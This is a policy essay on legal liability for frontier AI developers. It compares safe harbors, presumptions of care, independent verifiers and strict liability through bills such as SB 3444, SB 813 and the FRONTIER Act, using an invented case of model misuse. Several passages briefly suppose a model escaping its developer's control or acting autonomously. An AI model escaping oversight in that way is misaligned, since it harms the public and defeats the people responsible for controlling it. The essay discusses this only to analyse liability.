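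SB 3444 was a shield rather than a presumption because it did not treat adherence as evidence of care. Under a presumption, the families can still win by proving that the company was careless, even if the standard is clear and convincing evidence. Under SB 3444, they could have proved carelessness conclusively and still lost. Their expert's testimony that the tests were too easy would have helped only if it showed that the company had failed to meet one of the bill's conditions, or had known that the tests were inadequate and released the model anyway.

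OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill, since reckless developers would still have been liable, but the law professors Munis interviewed were nearly as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that people harmed by highly dangerous activities do not commonly have to prove intent or recklessness, and that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter at all. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

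OpenAI changed its position within weeks. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She explained that the company had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's structure, because the publication requirements existed only as conditions of the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which became the state's audit law. SB 3444 never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists its last action as a return to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

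### Narrower protections in other laws

Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers where someone else can catch the model's mistakes. A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors its AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, limits and safeguards, and the model specification contains the instructions that set its intended behavior. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

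The RISE Act's immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it missed that deadline and an injury resulted, it would lose immunity for that injury. SB 3444 had no comparable rule. Under the RISE Act, a developer could redact its model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify the redaction in writing.

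*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), which announced the bill, stressed that professionals would keep their legal duty to check the system's output and stand behind their advice. A patient whose doctor relied on a bad AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor, who would have had the developer's warnings. The sixty victims in the hypothetical case had no doctor or lawyer between them and the model, and the bill would not apply to their families' claim. The bill's reasoning also does not extend to catastrophic harm, because publishing a model's weaknesses does not help strangers protect themselves from it.

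Lummis introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025, and AIP's tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no later action. The Trump administration has since turned against protection for the biggest developers. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that Congress should not give AI labs a "blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent said the labs were asking for an exemption, but Bracken notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed only a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Bessent repeated his refusal in a television interview the following week, saying the labs "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going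 to destroy humanity*).

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration thinks existing liability law will keep AI safe better than new rules would. Anyone who believes that has good reason to oppose a safe harbor, because it would weaken the one safeguard they rely on. Stanciuc also describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If it passed, a presumption of reasonable care would not help a developer facing a claim under it.

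Colorado came closest to enacting such a presumption. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In a suit by the state's Attorney General, a developer that had complied with the act's specific duties would have received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The act also gave an affirmative defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation while following a recognized risk framework. The two it named were the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO 42001, an international standard. A company could not qualify by following a framework it had written itself.

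Nobody used either provision. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court with the support of the US Department of Justice, and on April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that will take effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

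Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk programs and the affirmative defenses. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defenses does companies little harm, because the new obligations are clear enough to make the defenses less necessary. Colorado thus dealt with vague standards another way, by replacing them with definite duties, such as telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them. It is much easier to write a definite duty for notifying a job applicant than for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

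Texas included a similar reward in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. The act bans certain harmful uses of AI, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. This protects the company only from the act's own penalties, not from a negligence suit by an injured person.

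### Who sets the protected standard

Colorado and Texas tied their protections to standards that outside bodies had written, while SB 3444 would have let each developer write its own. A developer could have promised three days of easy tests, run them, and been protected from any suit that did not prove recklessness. This is the developer that chooses the $6 million program in the economic example.

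Supporters can reply that publication limits how weak a developer's framework will be, because journalists, customers and rival companies can read it and a regulator can quote it. But under SB 3444, they would have had only a redacted summary. The recklessness exception would also have applied to a company that knew its tests were worthless, but proving that usually takes internal documents, and a company that never examined its tests closely would have few incriminating ones.

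A better reply is that lawmakers can set minimum requirements for any framework that earns protection. SB 3444 tried this with its seven topics, but they were too loose to exclude a bad protocol. A developer had to say "whether and how" it used outside assessors, so it could have said it used none. It also had to give examples of what it "may" do when a model reached a danger threshold, but did not have to commit to any of them.

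A statute could set stricter minimums. The RISE Act requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which would stop one company, but not a whole industry, from falling behind. Its 30-day deadline would keep a developer from relying on documents it had learned were wrong. For frontier models, a statute could also require tests in which skilled people work with the model for weeks, as the attackers did in the invented case, and make protection depend on following the framework both before and after release. Under those two rules, the company in that case would not have qualified for protection, and its tests might have uncovered the danger.

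A test that is demanding when a legislature writes it into law may be easy two years later, and a developer could still claim protection for passing it. An agency with the power to make rules, like New York's new office, could revise the minimums more often than a legislature. Even with good rules, somebody would have to judge whether a developer's tests met them. If that happens only in court, after a disaster, the developer is again waiting for a jury's verdict and has lost much of the certainty it wanted.

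## The case for a presumption only after independent verification

Supporters of independent verification would have outside experts judge a developer's tests early enough to fix them before a disaster. A private body licensed and supervised by the government would examine the developer's safety work, and only developers that satisfied it would gain legal protection.

Independent verification changes the basic fact behind the presumption. A certificate shows that a competent outsider who had seen the records and had no stake in the release thought the work was good, whereas adherence to a framework shows that the company kept its own rules. In the invented case of the sixty deaths, a verifier could have objected before release that a few days of testing with single questions would not reveal what patient attackers could do.

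### Regulatory markets and Ball's proposal

The idea owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy a licensed regulator's services. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

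*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme of this kind. A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that the developer had met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Government could authorize as many of these bodies as it saw fit, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers that stayed out would face lawsuits in the ordinary way.

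Ball thinks a conventional regulator would adapt too slowly. He takes no position on which method of oversight is best because he wants several to compete. He also lists work that only the developer can take primary responsibility for, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and monitoring for illicit requests. The legal protection is meant to reward companies for doing that work well.

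The three attackers in the invented case were users who misused the model, so under Ball's rule a certified company would owe the families nothing, however weak its tests turned out to be. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control and killed sixty people, no user would have misused it, and the families could sue for negligence as they can today. The rule would therefore remove liability for exactly the harm that evaluations for help with biological weapons are supposed to prevent. It's natural to hold a criminal more responsible than the maker of the criminal's tools, but those evaluations exist because of such criminals.

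There are three variants. The first is full protection against misuse claims. The second is a ceiling on damages. With a $1 billion ceiling, the families could still prove carelessness, but they would share at most a tenth of the $10 billion in harm. A ceiling addresses the worry about ruinous verdicts more directly than the other variants do, but it does nothing about the worry that a jury will misjudge a careful company. The third is a rebuttable presumption of care for all claims, including those that involve no misuse. It is broader than the first variant but much weaker, unless it also raises the standard of proof.

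Ball would also have the verifier oversee the whole company. He points out that developers update models almost weekly and may soon adjust them continuously, so a certificate for a particular model could quickly become outdated. Overseeing the company would also cover its internal processes and the models it uses only in-house.

### How much a certificate proves

The argument for giving certified developers a presumption is strongest when the verifier applies a higher standard of care than the court would. A company that meets the higher standard has also exercised reasonable care, so the presumption is correct whenever the certification is. The presumption's reliability therefore depends on how often verifiers certify companies that don't meet that standard.

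Suppose developers release 100 models, 70 of them after careful work and 30 after careless work. A strict verifier certifies 63 of the careful ones and 9 of the careless ones. Of its 72 certificates, 63 are deserved, so a certificate raises the chance that the developer was careful from 70% to about 88%. A lenient verifier certifies all 70 careful models and 24 of the careless ones. Of its 94 certificates, 70 are deserved, so a certificate raises that chance only from 70% to about 74%.

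A presumption would treat a lenient verifier's certificate the same as a stricter one's. A jury that heard how each verifier worked could tell the certificates apart. This is a reason to treat certificates as ordinary evidence unless the state can keep lenient verifiers out of the market. The California bill that first tried to enact this proposal ran into the same problem.

### Senate Bill 813

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 called its verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the state Attorney General would choose them by reviewing each applicant's plan, staff and independence from the AI industry. The plan would have to cover how the applicant would audit models and deal with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and models acting autonomously. It would also have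 to specify how large an update would require a new certificate for the model. Each designation would last three years.

The March 26, 2025 version made certification an affirmative defense. If a verifier had certified the model at the time of the injury, the developer, any business that deployed the model, and its users were not liable for personal injury or property damage it caused, except for intentional misconduct. This went further than Illinois's SB 3444, which would have left reckless developers liable. It also applied to harms of every size.

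The committee illustrated the problem with the example of a taxi company that buys self-driving cars running on a certified AI application. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the taxi company or the developer. The Attorney General could revoke the verifier's designation, but that would not help the family.

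The timing rule was also strange, because protection depended on whether the model had a certificate when the victim was hurt, even though the carelessness at issue might have happened a year earlier. A developer that tested its model badly, released it and obtained a certificate six months later would have been protected from then on. A coalition of California civil society groups also pointed out that a developer would have kept its protection while the verifier was withdrawing the certificate.

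At the end of April, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with "a rebuttable presumption of due care". The presumption would protect only developers, and a claimant could overcome it by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This was Thayer's kind of presumption, because the claimant only had to introduce contrary evidence, not persuade anyone that it was true. If the amendment had said nothing about rebuttal, a court might well have chosen Morgan's kind.

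In the families' suit, their expert's testimony would have ended the presumption, though a judge could arguably read the phrase "the court finds" as permission to weigh the expert's evidence first. Unless judges read it that way, SB 813 went from offering nearly complete immunity to offering almost no protection in about a month.

The amendments also required verifiers to certify specific models and applications rather than the companies that make them. This clarified what a certificate meant, but Ball had warned against this approach. A court would have had to decide whether the certificate still covered a model that its developer had since updated twenty times.

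The bill stalled in May 2025. Legislators redesigned it in 2026, and the governor signed it into law on September 9 of that year. A developer certified under the new law can claim only what the enacted text provides, so it cannot rely on the April 2025 presumption unless that text repeats its wording.

SB 813's short history shows how hard it is to set the reward in a voluntary scheme. Certification costs money and exposes a company's weaknesses to outsiders, and the presumption in the April 2025 version of the bill offered too little protection to make it worthwhile. More developers would seek certification if only clear and convincing evidence could rebut the presumption, but then some claimants would lose even after showing that the company was probably careless. No level of protection avoids both problems, although a very reliable verifier would make the second one rare.

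The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, which represent companies that stood to benefit, opposed even the stronger version of the bill, as it stood in March. The Chamber said that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning, and TechNet wanted California to build on existing standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both objected that the bill kept industry out of the verifying organizations. Consumer lawyers also opposed the bill because they thought courts could already take good standards into account without a new defense.

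### Who checks the verifiers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought independent review was a good idea but doubted that SB 813 should give developers immunity in exchange for it. The committee argued that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required, which would lead to "check-the-box" safety. It also argued that businesses using the model would have a reason not to investigate it, since anything they learned could later be used as evidence of intentional misconduct. The committee thought SB 813 would in practice set a maximum level of safety, whereas SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum.

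That criticism applied to the March version, which gave developers near-immunity. It is weaker against a presumption that a claimant can rebut with ordinary evidence, because a developer that ignores a risk that appears after certification can still lose.

The committee's worry about competition applies to any version of the proposal. Verifiers earn money by attracting developers, and a developer choosing between two verifiers has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. Ball expects competition to improve methods and says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Hadfield and Clark respond that government licenses the private regulators and can withdraw their licenses. Under SB 813, the Attorney General could revoke a verifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm.

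Threatening to revoke a verifier's license after a disaster is a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. Suppose the license is worth $100 million, and going easy on one client raises the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.3%. The expected loss from being lenient is 0.1% of $100 million, or $100,000. If the client pays $5 million and has a 10% chance of leaving a strict verifier, the expected loss from being strict is $500,000. A verifier that cared only about money would be lenient, and would probably never be caught, because even lenient verification leads to a disaster only three times in a thousand. Government therefore has to inspect verifiers' work even when nothing has gone wrong.

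SB 813 did little of this in its March form. Each verifier would audit its own independence and send the results to the Attorney General, who could not modify the verifier's plan. The committee found no specific provision for monitoring a verifier beyond this self-audit and an annual report. The civil society coalition pointed out that the Attorney General apparently had to designate at least one verifier even if no applicant was good enough. It also pointed out that the Attorney General could revoke a designation for breaking the plan only if the failure was systematic.

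Fathom, the group that brought the bill forward as its sponsor, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as verifiers. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it does mean that a group hoping to be a verifier helped write the rules for verifiers, and that the market might have had very few sellers at first.

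A group of academics and civil society experts replied, in a letter supporting the bill, that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write strong standards while staying accountable to government. McNerney agreed in April to have the Attorney General set baseline requirements for the plans and write conflict-of-interest rules. Verifiers would have had to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. The Attorney General could also have charged fees to cover the cost of supervision. These changes improved the bill, but disclosure would not stop a verifier from depending on one client.

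Another California bill from the same session, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was narrower. It proposed that the state enroll AI auditors and list them in a central repository for companies to use. Enrolled auditors could then perform the audits that other laws required. A register makes auditors easier to find, and easier to identify if they do bad work, but a court could learn little from it alone about whether a particular audit was strict.

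### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

The first detailed federal version of the idea is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill pending in committee. The bill provides for separate reviews of adherence and adequacy, which is its most useful contribution to the debate over presumptions.

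The review of adherence is an annual audit of "large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An outside auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

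The review of adequacy applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It also looks at risks from the company's internal use of its models.

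An IVO must report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the findings first. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has fourteen days to say what it will do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. If it thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

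In the invented case, the annual audit would have given the company a clean report, since the framework allowed testing that consisted of a few days of single questions. The IVO would have had to ask whether such tests could detect the danger. A presumption based on the audit would have the same weakness as one based on the developer's own records, because an auditor can confirm that a developer perfectly followed a poor framework. Only the IVO's finding addresses whether the risk management was adequate, which is what a court would be asked to presume.

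The bill does not directly penalize a developer for keeping safeguards that its IVO has called inadequate. It does penalize a developer that fails to answer the IVO's report or misrepresents its response, and regulations could specify when the developer must take corrective action. A presumption should therefore depend on a favorable finding from the IVO. If hiring a licensed IVO were enough, a developer could qualify even after ignoring everything the IVO told it.

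#### Acceptable risk and reasonable care

Even a favorable finding would not quite show reasonable care, because the bill asks IVOs a different question from the one a jury answers. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In symbols, with P the remaining probability of a disaster and L the loss it would cause, the model passes if

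anticipated benefits > P × L.

Learned Hand's formula instead weighs each precaution separately, so a company can meet the bill's standard and still be careless. Suppose its model will bring $2 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion attack. The expected harm is $100 million, far below the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable under the bill. But if longer tests costing $20 million would have halved the chance of an attack, they would have reduced the expected harm by $50 million, and omitting them was careless. The more useful a model is, the more precautions its developer could omit, even cheap ones, before the risk became unacceptable under the bill's definition.

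The bill's standard makes sense for deciding whether to stop a model, since a government should hesitate to block something whose benefits far exceed its risks, but it is a poor basis for presuming reasonable care. A legislature that wanted such a presumption would also have to ask the IVO whether the developer left out any precaution that was worth its cost. SB 813's "heightened care" was closer to what was needed, although that bill never defined the term.

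#### Who remains liable

The July bill gives developers no safe harbor, presumption or other protection from civil suits, and it creates no new right to sue them. It stops states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in frontier-safety transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence law fits that description, so the families' claim against the company would survive. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the restriction on states was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

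The protection goes to the IVOs. A licensed IVO is immune from all claims for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims must prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they cannot demand the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. As a matter of law, an IVO that acted consistently with its obligations under the bill has not committed willful misconduct. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the June draft already included liability protection for IVOs.

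An independent verification organization (IVO) with a few hundred staff could not pay for a $10 billion disaster, and without immunity it might refuse to assess dangerous models. But immunity also removes one of the few financial reasons for an IVO to be strict, so strictness has to come almost entirely from the licensing rules.

Those rules are better than SB 813's. The Under Secretary can license an IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate, and must revoke the license if models the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, even if nobody has been hurt. The exception is when the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, which could catch a lenient verifier even in a year when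 nothing goes wrong. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on how independent the IVOs were. Fathom praised the bill for setting one public standard and letting licensed verifiers compete over how to test for it.

Developers would still choose which IVO to hire, however, and the bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to regulation. If the government assigned IVOs to developers, or made developers switch IVOs every few years, IVOs would gain less repeat business by being lenient. But this would also reduce the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want, since an IVO with guaranteed clients has less reason to improve its methods.

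Groups working on AI safety reacted favorably to the July bill, but with reservations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the new version still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. That last change would let Illinois keep its own audits.

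### When verification is compulsory

Ball's proposal and SB 813 offered legal protection because verification was voluntary and developers needed a reason to take part. Hadfield and Clark would instead require companies to buy oversight, and recent legislation has mostly taken that approach. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires annual audits. The table shows that the legal protection offered has shrunk as verification has become compulsory.

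| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | No | Full protection from tort claims over user misuse |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, April 2025 | No | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence defeats |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | None |
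| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, if large or very large | None |

Even without a statute, the biggest companies have begun to accept outside auditors. On December 3, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring them (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding and a company could drop its auditor next year, but it weakens the claim that developers will accept outside auditors only if the law shields them from lawsuits.

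The other federal proposals make no such bargain either. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft treats verification and liability as complementary safeguards.

Compulsory verification therefore removes the main reason for the presumption, which was to encourage developers to volunteer for verification, but smaller reasons remain. For example, the FRONTIER Act requires the full assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. A developer with $2 billion could train an equally dangerous model and have to undergo only the audit of adherence. A presumption might persuade it to hire an IVO voluntarily. Congress could instead lower the threshold, which would be simpler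 and would not depend on the developer wanting the presumption, though it might burden a small company whose models posed little risk.

A presumption could also reward a company for accepting more scrutiny than the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, distinguishes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A legislature could require a lower level of all companies and reserve the presumption for those that choose the highest. The public would then gain much more from the presumption than if companies received it for a review they already had to undergo.

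Jurors don't need a presumption to hear what an expert concluded before the disaster, though supporters can still argue that hindsight makes it unfair to let jurors disregard that conclusion. The company can put the IVO's report in evidence and call its lead assessor as a witness, and a favorable opinion written before the disaster would be among the best evidence it could have. The families could use the same report if it criticized the company. A stronger presumption would mainly add the chance of ending the case early, which is valuable only if the verifier is reliable enough for a judge to decide the case without a jury.

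The greatest danger comes from combining protections that look reasonable separately. Under the FRONTIER Act, the families could not sue an IVO that had carelessly approved the company's tests, but they could still sue the company under the ordinary standard. If Congress also gave companies with a favorable finding a presumption that only clear and convincing evidence could rebut, the IVO's mistake would protect the company too. A jury that was 60% sure the company had been negligent would have to find for the company, and the families would have no claim against the IVO whose mistake had made that negligence harder to prove. Lawmakers who want to protect developers after verification would therefore need to make IVOs answerable for careless work, perhaps through compulsory insurance, or else keep the ordinary standard for developers.

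## The case against any presumption

Opponents of a presumption fall into two camps. One would keep ordinary negligence law and let juries decide how much weight to give adherence to a framework as evidence of care. The other would hold developers liable for some kinds of harm however careful they were, so that no court would have to decide whether their tests were good enough.

### The T.J. Hooper and the limits of custom

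In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two barges sank. Weather broadcasts had included a warning, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Tug companies did not yet generally supply receivers, so the owner had done roughly what its competitors did.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner responsible for lost barges even though tugs did not generally carry radio receivers. An adequate receiver was cheap and would have protected the barges. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Although the case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, lawyers have long treated it as the leading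 statement on custom in negligence law.

Hand also had a narrower basis for the decision, which was that there was no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. Where some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack." AI developers may often lack a settled custom too, because their frameworks share the same headings but prescribe different tests. If two of the company's competitors had spent months testing whether their models could help with biological weapons, the families in the invented case could point to those two.

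The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with custom is evidence of care and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither settles whether someone was negligent.

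Industry custom deserves some weight because people in a trade know more about it than jurors do, and because their practices show which precautions are practical. A jury should also hesitate before condemning what a whole industry does. But competitors can all save money by leaving out the same precaution, especially if the people it would protect are strangers. The families never dealt with the developer, so they couldn't refuse to buy from a careless company or insist on a lower price, as a customer can.

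Under Section 16, complying with a statute is likewise evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have done more. Legislators usually set a minimum for ordinary conditions, and a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. A comment in the older Restatement (Second) adds that a court may accept the statutory minimum as enough where nothing unusual called for extra precautions. A careful defendant can therefore sometimes win without any presumption. That helps AI developers less than it might, because California's SB 53 sets no minimum for their tests.

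In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) accept that a legislature may choose to protect developers who comply, but urge caution. A court can judge each case on its facts when the rules have fallen behind the technology. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency.

### Letting the jury judge the framework

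The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, opposed SB 813, the 2025 California bill that would have rewarded certified developers. It argued that courts can already give credit for good standards and reject poor ones.

Suppose the company in the invented case had a rival whose framework required six weeks of testing by skilled biologists, and both companies followed their frameworks exactly. A jury could treat the rival's compliance as strong evidence of care and the company's as almost worthless. A presumption based on compliance would treat the two alike unless the statute itself set a standard for the tests.

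The group's members earn fees from lawsuits, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound. The argument is strongest against the near-immunity in the March 2025 version of SB 813. It is weaker against the mild presumption that replaced the near-immunity in April, which it mainly shows to be unnecessary.

### When a framework helps the families

Under the evidence-only view, a published framework can also count against the developer. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a suit over a crash involving a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's own safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. Such a rule is a sign that the employer thought the precaution practical. If the company in the invented case had promised six weeks of testing and stopped after three days, it could hardly argue that six weeks was an unreasonable burden.

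A competitor's framework can have a similar effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. So if most developers promise long tests and carry them out, a company that promises short ones can be negligent even if it keeps its promise. This gives companies some reason to strengthen their frameworks, and a presumption based on each company's own document would remove that reason.

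One objection is that this punishes ambitious promises, as SB 53's penalties already do. Two things reduce this problem. The families can also use competitors' more ambitious frameworks against a company that promised less, and the jury can decide that a missed promise was trivial or went beyond what reasonable care required. But a cautious lawyer will still advise a developer to promise less, and the evidence-only view does not fully solve that problem.

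A presumption would also be one-sided if it rewarded developers for following their frameworks but attached no consequence to breaking them. California already presumes that a speeding driver was negligent. A legislature could likewise presume that a developer was negligent if it broke an important commitment in its framework and the breach led to the kind of harm the commitment was meant to prevent. Sponsors of safe harbors have shown little interest in adding such a rule.

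### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

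The figures used earlier for the effects of uncertain standards also illustrate the economic case. Due care costs the developer $10 million and leaves $20 million in expected harm, while a weaker program costs $6 million and leaves $30 million. If the developer must pay for all the harm, due care costs it $30 million in total and the weaker program $36 million. It will choose due care, and it will not spend another $2 million on reports that impress jurors but prevent no harm. The developer, rather than the court, has to work out which program is better, and it is in a better position to do so than a judge, a jury or a verifier.

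Strict liability also affects whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the model would bring in $25 million before any safety costs. Under a perfectly accurate negligence rule, a careful developer pays only the $10 million for precautions and makes $15 million. But the release also causes $20 million in expected harm, so if nobody else benefits, it leaves society $5 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear both costs, $30 million in total, and would not release the model.

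The best economic objection to strict liability is that it can prevent releases that would benefit society, because companies capture only part of the value of something like a new medical research tool. In the same example, if users would gain another $40 million beyond what they pay, releasing the model would leave society $35 million better off, yet strict liability would still stop the developer. Supporters can reply that society could subsidize such models without making victims bear the cost of accidents, but no strict liability proposal discussed here includes a subsidy.

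### Gabriel Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, argued for strict liability in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that training and deploying the most advanced systems should count as abnormally dangerous because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Negligence law requires a victim to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If a disaster happened because the whole field lacks a method for controlling such systems, there may be no such precaution.

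Weil also deals with disasters too large for any court to compensate. He proposes that courts charge for that risk in smaller cases that reveal it, through punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. In a simplified form, the extra award would be

punitive damages = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of the smaller case.

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a related $100 million accident. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer take account of that harm, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the accident.

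This reasoning is coherent, but courts are unlikely to adopt it because it would require major changes in the law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation are constitutional. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate tiny probabilities that nobody can measure well.

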